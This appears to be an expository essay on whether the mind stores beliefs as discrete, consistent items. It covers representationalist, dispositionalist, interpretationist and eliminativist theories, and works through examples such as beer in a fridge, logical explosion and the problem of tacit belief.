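# Is the mind an orderly store of beliefs? Representational disorder and the structure of belief

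## What it means to store beliefs, and what disorder in the store would be

In philosophy and cognitive science, a belief is the attitude a person has when they take something to be true. Beliefs in this sense include mundane ones as well as creeds and convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People hold a vast number of such beliefs but think about only a few at any moment, so it is natural to suppose that the mind keeps the rest in some kind of store.

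That picture assumes that each belief is a separate item, which a mind can add, look up or lose, and that all the items together form one consistent body of information. Philosophers have disputed both assumptions. Doubts about separate items go back at least to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and psychologists have since found a good deal of evidence about whether beliefs are consistent. The dispute also matters for machines. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, point out that large language models might count as believers on more theories of belief than chess computers did.

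### Beer in the fridge

The stock example in this literature is beer in a fridge. Mandelbaum and Ballarini say that Sydney walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and wanted one. The explanation needs both the belief and the desire. If Sydney wanted a beer but thought the fridge was empty, she would go to the shop, and if she knew about the beer but wasn't thirsty, she would stay on the sofa.

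Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge. The content of this belief is a proposition, a claim that is true or false. Propositions don't belong to any particular language. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one, and a German housemate could share Sydney's belief without knowing any English. The housemate could also take a different attitude to the same proposition, and hope or doubt that there is beer in the fridge. Philosophers call belief, hope, doubt and desire "propositional attitudes" because they are attitudes to propositions.

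A representation is a physical state of a system that carries content about something and can affect what the system does. A note on the fridge door reading "beer inside" is one, and some pattern in Sydney's brain may be another. Sydney and the housemate can believe the same proposition, but each would need their own representation of it.

On the storage view, when Sydney sees the beer on Monday, her mind forms a representation with that content and files it in long-term memory. On Thursday she feels like a drink, retrieves the representation, does a little practical reasoning and heads for the kitchen. In between, she has what philosophers call a standing belief. The belief is "occurrent" while she is using it.

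Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, describes the same behaviour without appealing to storage. On this account, to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to go there when you want one, to say "yes" when asked whether there is any, and to feel surprise if you open the door and find none. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether a stored representation underlies these dispositions: "Maybe there's a representation really stored in there; maybe not."

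### Four theories of what believing is

These two tellings go with two of the four main theories of belief.

Representationalists hold that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge because a representation with that content plays the right role in her mind. Jerry Fodor, the best-known of them, thought these representations were sentences in an inner "language of thought".

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason as people who believe it typically do. On this view, anyone with those dispositions has the belief, regardless of what mechanism produces the dispositions.

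Interpretationists hold that Sydney has the belief if the best rational interpretation of her behaviour includes it. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the two most prominent interpretationists, both accept that incompatible interpretations can sometimes fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland think there are no beliefs, because nothing in the mind fits the description of a belief. People may keep talking about beliefs, as they still talk about the sun "going down", but eliminativists think a mature science of the mind would drop the word.

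Schwitzgebel estimates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representationalist picture. He is a dispositionalist, so the estimate does not favor his own view.

### The box and the web

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021) begins with two metaphors that philosophers use for belief storage. One is the belief box, a warehouse that holds mental representations. The other is the web of belief, a single network that connects everything a person believes.

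Sydney could believe that there is beer in the fridge, want there to be, or merely imagine it, and on the representationalist view all three involve a representation with the same content. Saying that the representation is in her "belief box" means that it behaves as beliefs do. Perception can cause it, it can enter into inferences, and together with a desire it leads to action. The term refers to this role, not to a physical structure in the head. Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that the metaphor was never meant to describe how the contents are arranged, which leaves open whether they are orderly or disorderly.

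The web is a claim about how beliefs are arranged. Taken at face value, it connects even Sydney's belief that 9 × 3 = 27 with her beliefs about where her parents were born, and the entire network guides what she thinks and does at any one time. This sounds extravagant, but people find it attractive because evidence about one subject can turn out to matter for almost any other. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's example, you learned all you know about pop music and palaeontology from the same friend, and you then discover that the friend is a liar. Your beliefs about velociraptors ought to weaken along with your beliefs about bands. It is easier to see how they could if all of them sit in one structure.

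The image comes from W. V. Quine, who in 1951 compared a person's beliefs to a field of force that experience continually adjusts, and who later, with J. S. Ullian, called it a web. Scholars still argue over whether Quine meant this as psychology. Bendaña and Mandelbaum turn it into psychology by spelling out five theses:

- Unity: all beliefs sit in a single database.
- Quineanism: when people revise a belief, the revision is sensitive to properties of their beliefs taken as a whole.
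- Consistency: when one belief changes, the others adjust to remain consistent with the change.
- Uniqueness: the store holds no duplicate representations.
- Conservatism: the more revisions a change would require, the less likely it is to happen.

They say only that the list is implicit in many modern models of how the mind works, not that any one philosopher has endorsed all of it.

A disorderly store would hold several copies of some beliefs (violating Uniqueness) and some beliefs that contradict others (violating Consistency), and its owner could never use all of it at once (violating Unity). No established term covers this condition, but "representational disorder" describes it well enough.

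Of the three failures, the failure of Unity is the hardest to define. Because Bendaña and Mandelbaum count databases partly by patterns of access, they see no important difference between a mind with two databases, only one of which it can open at a time, and a mind with one database, half of which is always out of reach. They find it an interesting further question what evidence could distinguish poor organisation from a poor search procedure, but concede that they have "absolutely no idea" how to answer it.

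### Discreteness and order

The word "warehouse" conflates two questions about belief. One is whether each belief is a discrete item that is either in the store or not. The other is whether the beliefs as a whole are unified and consistent, like the inventory of a well-run warehouse. Someone can hold that beliefs are discrete but deny that they are orderly.

A slightly different version of the story shows this. When her housemate asks, Sydney sincerely says that there is beer in the fridge. Yet every evening she stops on the way home to buy beer, remarking that there is none in the house. Does she believe there is beer in the fridge?

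If beliefs are discrete items, there are at least two ways to describe Sydney. Perhaps she has stored one representation and keeps failing to retrieve it at the shop, in which case her store is in order and only the retrieval is faulty. Or perhaps she has stored two contradictory representations, and retrieves one in the kitchen and the other at the shop. If beliefs are not discrete items, a complete description could also be that she has some of the dispositions of a person who believes there is beer in the fridge and lacks others. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case of belief, in which it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that the person believes the proposition.

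| Position | Is each belief a separate stored item? | Is the whole unified and consistent? | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete and orderly | Yes | Yes, or nearly: all beliefs belong to one connected web | Fodor, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini classify him |
| Discrete and disorderly | Yes | No: separate stores can contradict and duplicate one another | Bendaña and Mandelbaum |
| Not discrete at all | No: a person matches a pattern of dispositions more or less closely | The question changes: conflict produces in-between cases | Schwitzgebel |

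Mandelbaum and Ballarini attribute to Fodor the view that beliefs form a single connected web. That is a commitment to unity, so Fodor's place in the table doesn't imply that he thinks people never contradict themselves.

The last row has no disorderly version. Schwitzgebel argues that nothing in principle stops a mind from storing both "P" and "not P", but a person cannot have the full pattern of dispositions that goes with believing P and also the full pattern that goes with believing its opposite, just as no one can be both a thorough extravert and a thorough introvert. So where Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who have a worked-out theory of separate stores, would find two contradictory beliefs, Schwitzgebel finds one mixed pattern. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, goes further and calls the picture of discrete stored contents a cartoon sketch of the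 mind.

One view doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Elisabeth Camp, have suggested that the representations behind belief are, or can be, more like maps than sentences. Suppose Sydney's mind contains a floor plan of the house, with the fridge drawn in the kitchen and the beer inside it. If the fridge is redrawn in the garage, the beer moves too and its distance from the sofa changes, with no further work. The plan is certainly a representation, but it is hard to say how many beliefs it contains. If Sydney's mind stores sentences instead, changing "the fridge is in the kitchen" to "the fridge is in the garage" leaves "the beer is in the kitchen" unchanged until Sydney draws the inference. Sentence-like storage therefore makes inconsistency easy to explain, while someone who defends maps would probably have to explain it by saying that Sydney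 has more than one map.

### Consistency, closure and what one contradiction does

"Consistent" has an exact meaning in logic, and so does the related term "closed". Take three sentences:

- (a) There is beer in the fridge.
- (b) If there is beer in the fridge, there is beer in the kitchen.
- (c) There is no beer in the kitchen.

A set of beliefs is consistent if all its members can be true together. Any two of these sentences can be true together, but all three cannot. For instance, if the fridge is in the garage, (a) and (c) are true and (b) is false. No sentence directly contradicts another, so a person could believe all three for years without noticing the inconsistency.

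A set is closed if it contains everything that follows from its members. In symbols, B is closed when Cn(B) = B, where Cn(B) is the set of all consequences of B. The set containing just (a) and (b) is consistent but not closed, because "there is beer in the kitchen" follows from them but is not in the set. Adding it doesn't close the set, since "there is beer in the kitchen or in the bath" also follows, and so on without end.

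A finite mind could not store a closed set of beliefs item by item, and representationalists don't claim that it does. They distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores explicitly, from tacit ones, which follow quickly from what it stores. Someone who stores the belief that there are eight planets tacitly believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, similarly notes that a person needn't store "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" separately from closely related beliefs. Tacit belief extends only as far as inference is quick, which is a matter of degree, but closure has no such limit. A person whose beliefs were closed, and who accepted the axioms of arithmetic, would believe every theorem that follows from them.

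Suppose that Sydney believes (a), (b) and (c), and that her beliefs are closed under classical logic, the logic taught in standard textbooks. Then she also believes each line of the following argument.

1. There is beer in the kitchen. (From (a) and (b).)
2. There is no beer in the kitchen. (This is (c).)
3. Either there is beer in the kitchen or the moon is hollow. (From line 1, since an "or" sentence is true whenever one side of it is.)
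4. The moon is hollow. (From lines 2 and 3: line 2 rules out one side, so the other must hold.)

The argument works with any proposition in place of the one about the moon, including "the moon is not hollow". So under classical logic, the only set of beliefs that is both closed and inconsistent is the set of all propositions. Logicians call this result explosion. Graham Priest, Koji Tanaka and Zach Weber, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), trace the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

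In classical logic, inconsistent beliefs entail every claim. Nobody believes every claim, so anyone with inconsistent beliefs has beliefs that are not closed under classical logic. People do hold inconsistent beliefs, "notoriously" so according to Priest and colleagues, who think this may even be rational. Their example is the paradox of the preface. A careful author believes each claim in a long book but, knowing what books are like, also believes that at least one of the claims is false. These beliefs cannot all be true. But the author's position looks quite sensible in terms of credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. An author with a credence of 0.99 in each of 300 independent claims should have a credence of only about 0.05 that all 300 are true.

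One response to explosion is to keep classical logic and accept that people draw only some of the consequences of what they believe. Another is to adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. There are many such logics. In the one Priest proposed in 1979, a sentence can be both true and false. If "there is beer in the kitchen" is both, and "the moon is hollow" is simply false, then lines 2 and 3 are each at least true but line 4 is not, so the last step fails.

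The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski had blocked the same step in 1948 in a different way. He modelled a discussion in which each speaker is consistent but the speakers disagree. One says there is beer in the kitchen, and so must accept that either there is beer in the kitchen or the moon is hollow. Another says there is no beer in the kitchen. Both statements belong to the discussion, but no single speaker accepts both of the premises needed to conclude that the moon is hollow.

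Philosophers who think the mind is fragmented propose something similar for a single person. *The fragmented mind* (Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri) describes the thesis that a person's overall belief state divides into several smaller states, or fragments, which need not form a consistent and closed system together. On that view, Sydney can contradict herself about the beer and still draw ordinary conclusions from what she believes, as long as no single fragment contains all the premises for concluding that the moon is hollow.

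## Beliefs as sentences stored in the head, 1949 to 1993

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle treats belief as a tendency rather than something people store. He groups "believe" with expressions such as being keen on angling or addicted to smoking. He puts "know" among the verbs for skills, because someone who knows a thing can get it right. Ryle uses this difference to explain why we ask how a person knows something but why they believe it.

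Ryle's example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. For Ryle, to have this belief is to be prone to move warily, warn others, agree with anyone who says the ice is thin, object when someone denies it, work out what follows, shudder, and imagine disasters. He writes that these tendencies "hang together on a common propositional hook", meaning that you would have to mention thin ice to describe any of them.

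Accounts of this kind had largely gone out of fashion by the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives two standard objections. One, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm in 1957, is that nobody can say what a believer would do without mentioning the person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep water off and mind getting wet. This defeats any attempt to define belief in terms of outward behaviour. The other objection is that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour at all. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong might have taken care never to act on that belief.

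Neither objection weakens Ryle's account much, since his list includes private shudders and imaginings as well as outward behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he held none of the main tenets that people now associate with philosophical behaviourism. The more serious objection is that he offers no mechanism. We can use the propositional hook to recognise that the warning, the shudder and the wary skating belong together, but Ryle doesn't explain what about the skater produces all three, or why all three stop when a friend drills a hole and finds a foot of solid ice.

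The psychologists and philosophers who founded cognitive science wanted that kind of explanation. Jerry Fodor retold their break with behaviourism as a fairy tale in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985). A Wicked Behaviorist decides that he can do without perceptual processes because perception is just conditioned reflexes. A Handsome Cognitivist answers that we perceive more than the stimulus contains, so the perceiver must be adding information through some computation. Thinking is even less like a reflex. You will blink if an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. But which chess move you make depends on whether you are trying to win, what you believe about the position, and what you believe about your opponent's beliefs. Fodor's villain is a psychologist, but the chess example applies to Ryle too. If behaviour depends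 on what someone believes, there should be an account of how the beliefs affect it.

### The language of thought

Fodor gave his account in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and refined it in 1987. William of Ockham had worked out a systematic version of the basic idea around 1323, but it then received little attention for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* divides the modern theory into several parts that a person could accept or reject separately.

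Some philosophers hold that the mind contains sentences in an inner language, usually called Mentalese and shown here in capitals. Its words combine into sentences as English words do, so the meaning of WHALES ARE MAMMALS depends on what its words mean and how they are arranged. A complex sentence also has simpler ones as physical parts, so a brain that contains WHALES ARE MAMMALS AND SALMON ARE FISH also contains a token of WHALES ARE MAMMALS. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that philosophers who hold this view mean it literally when they talk of sentences "written" in the head.

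Then there is the claim about belief itself. Fodor analyses a propositional attitude as a relation between a thinker and one of these sentences:

> X believes that P if and only if there is a mental sentence S such that X believes\* S and S means that P.

Without the asterisk, the definition would be circular. To believe\* a sentence is to have it in the belief box, and to desire\* it is to have it in the desire box. Fodor left it to psychologists to discover exactly what role each box stands for.

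On this theory, thinking is a causal sequence of such sentences. When you infer that Moby Dick is a mammal, tokens of WHALES ARE MAMMALS and MOBY DICK IS A WHALE cause a token of MOBY DICK IS A MAMMAL.

Fodor added that these causal steps depend on the form of the sentences, not their meaning. Given a sentence of the form P AND Q, a mechanism can derive P, whatever P and Q are about. Logicians had already shown how to state rules of inference in terms of the shapes of symbols, so that true premises always lead to true conclusions. In 1936 Alan Turing had described a simple machine that follows such rules. The states of a physical system could therefore follow one another in a sensible order even though the system did not understand its symbols. For Fodor this was the theory's great attraction, because it showed how matter could reason.

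### Sydney's walk to the fridge

Sydney, who wanted a beer and thought there was some in the fridge, makes a good test case. Suppose that three sentences are in place before she gets up:

- In the belief box: BEER IS IN THE FRIDGE.
- Also in the belief box: IF BEER IS IN THE FRIDGE THEN (IF I GO TO THE FRIDGE THEN I DRINK BEER).
- In the desire box: I DRINK BEER.

Suppose also that her mind follows two rules. Rule A adds the sentence Y to the belief box when that box contains both X and IF X THEN Y. Rule B puts X in a third box, for intentions, when the desire box contains Y, the belief box contains IF X THEN Y, and X describes something Sydney can do.

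1. Rule A finds that BEER IS IN THE FRIDGE matches the front half of the long conditional. It adds the back half, IF I GO TO THE FRIDGE THEN I DRINK BEER, to the belief box.
2. Rule B finds that I DRINK BEER, in the desire box, matches the end of this new sentence. It puts I GO TO THE FRIDGE in the intention box.
3. Sydney's motor system takes over and she gets up.

A serious model would need more, including a way to weigh the beer against staying comfortable on the sofa, but this one shows what "following the form" means. Both steps consist of matching strings, so the process would run the same way if you replaced BEER with a nonsense word throughout.

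The rules don't have to be sentences in any box. Fodor said explicitly that a mind can be built to conform to a rule without containing a statement of it. Sydney needs a representation of the rule only if he consults it, as a beginner in logic might.

The model also requires strings to match exactly. If the desire box had contained I DRINK LAGER, neither rule would have made Sydney get up from the sofa, because LAGER and BEER are different strings. She would need another sentence connecting them. Real people go to the fridge in such cases without noticing any gap, which is an early sign of the problem of tacit belief.

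The theory explains two abilities that a list of tendencies does not. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, on Fodor's view because the two thoughts are made of the same words in a different order. A finite vocabulary and some rules of combination would also explain how people can think indefinitely many new thoughts (about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on). Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made both arguments in 1988. The second is weaker, since nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts and a critic can decline to explain a capacity that no one has fully exercised. The first avoids this objection, but it supports structured representations in general rather than sentences in particular. Maps also have recombinable parts, and a system that can show the river north of the mountain can usually show the mountain north of the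 river.

### Anything may bear on anything

Sydney's inference was easy because the relevant sentences were already available. But Fodor himself thought that explaining how people decide what to believe was a serious problem for the theory.

Fodor raised the problem in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), a book mostly about perception. He argued that we perceive through modules, which are special-purpose systems with access only to their own limited databases. His best evidence was the persistence of illusions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in different directions. One line still looks longer after you have measured both, because the system that makes it look longer has no access to what you know.

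He thought belief revision has no such limits. He called it "isotropic", meaning that anything a person believes may bear on anything else. Sydney might become less confident that there is beer in the fridge when she hears that her brother's football team has won, because he has a key to the house and celebrates his team's wins. No one building a database on the contents of fridges would think to include football results.

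He also called it "Quinean", meaning that how well a belief is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs. If Sydney opens the fridge and finds no beer, she might think that her brother came round, or that burglars broke in and took nothing else. The burglar explanation is worse because it is less simple and would make her revise more of her other beliefs. Both simplicity and the amount of revision depend on her beliefs as a whole, so nobody could judge them by inspecting one sentence at a time.

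This is awkward for a theory on which mental processes follow the form of sentences. BURGLARS TOOK THE BEER has the same form in every head that contains it, but believing it would be disruptive for Sydney and would hardly change anything for a neighbour who already thinks a gang of beer thieves is working the street. So a mechanism can't use the sentence's form to determine how disruptive the belief would be.

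The mechanism could examine the entire store every time, but even checking whether a set of sentences is consistent quickly becomes impractical as the set grows. The textbook method is to go through every combination of true and false, and a hundred independent sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need around 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist, but no known method is fast in every case, and people have far more than a hundred beliefs. Alternatively, the mechanism could examine only the relevant part of the store. Then something has to pick out that part, and if belief revision is isotropic, it could be anywhere in the store.

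Fodor, the best-known defender of stored sentences, concluded that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on thought and the fixation of belief, and he suspected that this was because they aren't modular. So he also held that nobody could explain how the stored beliefs are kept up to date.

How serious this problem is depends on whether people revise their beliefs so globally. Fodor's main reason for thinking they do was an analogy with science, which he described in the 1985 précis as the same kind of process on a larger scale. Scientists do draw on distant fields and prefer theories that are simple overall, but they work over decades, in large groups, with libraries. One person wondering about beer may check a few things that come to mind and stop. Peter Carruthers's *On Fodor's Problem* reverses the argument, reasoning that if the mind is computational, its computations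 must be feasible, and that there is good reason to think only modular ones are. Carruthers therefore tries to build distinctively human thought out of modular parts, including some that we already use to interpret what other people say and decide whether to trust it. On such a view, people at best approximate the orderly web. Fodor's argument shows that isotropic and Quinean revision would be very hard to compute, which is also a reason to doubt that people do it.

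### Cynthia's beers

Solving the updating problem would still leave the question of how many sentences the store contains. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) introduces this question with the example of Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100. If so, she believes that there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102, fewer than a million, and so on. She would agree to any of these if asked, would be surprised to find any of them false, and relies on them when she assumes there is room for the milk. But her brain can't store a separate sentence for each of these beliefs, because there are infinitely many.

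Representationalists, including Hartry Field in 1978 and William Lycan in 1986, noticed the difficulty. The usual solution was to say that only a few of Cynthia's beliefs are core, or stored, and the rest are tacit. Her core belief might be that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. It follows quickly that there are fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on. Given other things she knows, it also follows that there are four bottles of beer in the fridge and some cheap beer in the kitchen.

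Philosophers discussed this distinction until the early 1990s and then largely lost interest. Schwitzgebel thinks they should have been more worried. He criticizes what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, in the spirit of Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. Its central thesis, which he calls Presence, is that in standard cases a person who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in the mind. The view also holds that such a representation is normally either present or absent, with nothing in between, and that people act and reason as they do because they retrieve particular representations rather than similar ones. Schwitzgebel raises two other problems for this view, but the problem of tacit belief is the oldest.

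#### Is the standard case a rarity?

Accepting the core/tacit distinction means giving up much of Presence. Schwitzgebel leaves aside the infinite series of numbers and counts only the ordinary ways of describing Cynthia's beer. Nine variables, such as location, price, brand and type of container, with ten values each, yield 10⁹ closely related beliefs. If she stored only one per cent of them, she would still have 10 million representations about the beer. So nearly all of her beliefs must be tacit, and the "standard" case, a stored belief, is very unusual.

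Fodor had answered a similar example in 1987. You believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though you have probably never considered it. Fodor said that his theory covers only core cases, in which an attitude plays a causal role in a mental process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Until the question comes up, your belief about Jupiter isn't causing anything, so the theory doesn't require a stored sentence for it. Likewise, in the milk example, Cynthia expects room on the shelf because of the stored sentence about four bottles. Her belief that there are fewer than 100 is just a further fact about a person with that sentence in her head.

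This reply also covers a harder case. Daniel Dennett, reviewing *The Language of Thought* in 1977, reported a conversation in which a programmer said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting play, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no sentence with that meaning, and none followed quickly from what it did contain. On Fodor's view, the program represents positions on the board and never consults a rule about queens, so such a sentence would have no role in it.

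This seems a sound defence of a scientific theory, since Fodor wasn't trying to capture everything we ordinarily call belief, just as a chemist who studies H₂O isn't trying to capture everything that comes out of a tap. But the defence weakens the theory's appeal, much of which came from everyday explanations such as "Sydney went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it". If most of the beliefs we mention in such explanations are tacit, then the truth of the explanation gives us little reason to think that Sydney has a sentence with that content, and she may instead have one about Lucky Lager.

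#### Is 112 divisible by 3?

A representationalist who wants to count tacit beliefs as real beliefs could weaken Presence and say that to believe that P is to have a stored representation from which P can be swiftly derived. Schwitzgebel objects that this counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can work out in a second or two that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But most people who know the rule did not believe this about 112 until they did the sum; they were only disposed to believe it. In 1994 Robert Audi drew this distinction between believing and being disposed to believe, which is not the same as the distinction between core and tacit beliefs.

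The natural repair is to ask how the derivation happens as well as how long it takes. Cynthia finds it obvious, as soon as you ask, that there are fewer than 101 beers. To tell whether 112 is divisible by 3, you have to remember the rule, apply it and look at the result. So the representationalist can define a tacit belief as one that the mind would produce from its core beliefs automatically, without deliberate reasoning. Some cases will be borderline, and someone who spends all day dividing by 3 may well find the answer for 112 obvious, but the definition should allow for both.

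However, the repair brings representationalism closer to dispositionalism. For the great majority of beliefs, the test is now whether a person is ready to treat P as obvious, and dispositionalists have always cared about that kind of readiness. Representationalism still differs in requiring that a stored representation explain the readiness. Fodor's own position doesn't need the repair, because he can leave tacit beliefs out of his theory and so doesn't have to say which are genuine.

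#### What if the store contains a contradiction?

Swift derivability looks even worse if any of Cynthia's core beliefs contradict each other. She could then derive any claim in a few short steps, because a contradiction entails every claim in classical logic (the principle of explosion). Schwitzgebel concludes that she would arguably have a tacit belief in every claim.

The representationalist has a good answer, which is that "derivable" has to mean derivable by the processes the mind really uses. Suppose Sydney's belief box contained both BEER IS IN THE FRIDGE and BEER IS NOT IN THE FRIDGE. Her Rule A only copies out the back half of a conditional already in the store, so it could never produce THE MOON IS HOLLOW unless that sentence was already part of something she believed. Human beings have more rules than this. But to get from the contradiction to THE MOON IS HOLLOW, someone has to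 bring the two conflicting beliefs together and then take a step that nobody takes without a reason, such as adding "or the moon is hollow". A logic student could do this, but it would be deliberate reasoning, like the sum with 112.

So contradictions are a serious problem only for someone who defines tacit belief by logical consequence alone. But anyone who appeals instead to the mind's actual processes needs some evidence of what those processes are.

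#### Could anyone find out which beliefs are core?

Schwitzgebel thinks this evidence is missing. Cynthia might store "there's beer in the fridge" and derive the belief about Lucky Lager, or the reverse. She might also store both, or store neither and derive both from something else. On the industrial-strength view, one of these is correct. But he knows of no findings in cognitive science that support such a sharp division, and he doubts that existing methods could realistically test for one. Researchers could time Cynthia's answers to questions about beer and about Lucky Lager, but a difference might only reflect how long it takes to process the words. They could look for activity in brain regions associated with inference, but those regions might be active for many other reasons.

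Fodor would probably have answered that nobody has to test the distinction on its own. He argued for Mentalese as part of the best available explanation of perception, decision-making and language, and scientists often accept a theory before they can observe everything it implies. This is a fair argument that Cynthia's mind contains sentences of some kind, but it doesn't show which ones.

A representationalist could also propose a better experiment than timing, which is to convince Cynthia that Lucky Lager has always been a brand of lemonade. If she had been deriving "there's beer in the fridge" from her belief about Lucky Lager, she should lose the derived belief as soon as she accepts this. If she had stored it separately, it might survive for a while, and she might go to the fridge that evening for a beer. The result would be hard to interpret, because a person who had stored both beliefs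 might correct both at once, and a trip to the fridge might be mere habit. Still, the two hypotheses make somewhat different predictions, so it is too strong to call the question untestable. It does seem to be untested, which is a problem for a theory that depends so much on which representations a person has.

A theory can avoid most of these problems by allowing beliefs that are not stored as sentences. A mental picture of the fridge with four bottles in the door already represents that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101 and so on, so the mind need not store or derive each of these as a further belief. But pictures and maps are poor at expressing "if", "or" and "not". Sydney's walk to the fridge depended on a conditional, and it is hard to see how a picture could represent one. Many cognitive scientists therefore think that the mind uses several formats, and Fodor himself allowed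 for images alongside Mentalese.

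## Belief without separate stored items: interpretation and elimination, 1971 to 1995

From the early 1970s several philosophers asked what would follow if nothing in the head corresponded to single beliefs in any format, whether a sentence in Mentalese or a mental map. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett answered that people would still have beliefs, because having a belief means that an interpreter can best make sense of you by attributing it to you. Paul Churchland thought there were probably no beliefs, and in 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon built a small neural network to show how that could be true.

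### The principle of charity

Davidson imagines someone trying to understand a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language, with only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a being has beliefs if such an interpreter could in principle understand it.

The interpreter has to find out both what the speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes. Suppose the speaker opens an empty fridge and says a short sentence with conviction. It could mean "there's no beer", which is true, or "there's plenty of beer", in which case she is wrong about what is in front of her. Almost any translation will fit if the interpreter is willing to attribute strange enough beliefs.

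Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which Quine had used before him. You interpret speakers so that their beliefs are mostly true, as you see it, and largely consistent. Once you have a rough idea of what they believe, you can work out what their words mean. Davidson thought we do this with our friends too. If a ketch sails past and a friend with good eyesight admires the "yawl", your friend is probably using "yawl" for what you call a ketch, rather than misjudging where the rear mast stands.

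Davidson thought nobody could attribute beliefs without charity. Sydney can be wrong about whether there is beer in the fridge because she is right about a great deal else, such as what fridges are and that beer comes in bottles. If she were wrong about all of that too, we would have no reason to say her mistake was about beer.

### The intentional stance

Dennett arrived at a similar view in 1971 by thinking about chess computers. You could try to predict a computer's next move from its circuitry or its program, but if it plays well, your best hope is to ask what a sensible player who wanted to win would do. Dennett calls these three strategies the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. We take the physical stance when we predict the curve of a diver's fall, and the design stance when we predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. When Heddy boards up her windows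 and stocks up on provisions, we take the intentional stance and say that she believes a hurricane may be coming.

For Dennett, to believe something is to behave in a pattern that an observer can capture economically by taking the intentional stance and attributing that belief. What produces the pattern doesn't matter, so he accepts that a sophisticated enough chess machine has beliefs. On his view, Cynthia believes that there are fewer than 101 beers in her fridge if attributing that belief makes sense of what she does, even if she has no stored sentence saying so and no procedure for deriving one.

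### Patterns with noise in them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replies to the obvious complaint that this makes beliefs a useful fiction. He uses six pictures made of dots. A program printed each one as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to form five black bars, and changed some of the dots at random. It changed 1 per cent of the dots in the cleanest picture and 50 per cent in the worst, where nobody can see any bars.

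Dennett uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness to say when the bars are really there. You can always transmit a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. The picture contains a real pattern if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. "Ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is much shorter for the cleanest picture, but the saving shrinks as the number of exceptions grows. If the program flips each dot with probability p, the best possible code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(p) bits on average, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise, 422 at 10 per cent and 730 at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent it is the full 900, so no pattern is left.

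A pattern can therefore be real even if it has many exceptions, and Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way. He calls this view "mild realism" to distinguish it from Fodor's "industrial-strength Realism", which holds that the pattern in behaviour must come from a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain.

Predicting a system's behaviour this way can take far less calculation. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off, and its next state depends on its eight neighbours. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it switches on; otherwise it switches off. Some arrangements of cells travel across the grid, and in principle one could build a computer from them that filled about ten trillion cells. If that computer were playing chess, you could predict its behaviour by calculating the future of every cell or by working out White's best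 move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly, but you can do it in your head.

Dennett also suggests why beliefs might look like separate items even if the process behind them doesn't consist of separate items. He starts another picture with dots that are dense in some places and thin out gradually, leaving no edges. He then moves a small window around at random and gives every dot inside it the majority colour. After enough rounds, sharp-edged bars appear. He and Churchland think language has a similar effect. Sydney's state of mind may be graded and complicated, but when her housemate asks about the beer she says "yes" or "no", and her answer makes the state look more definite than it is.

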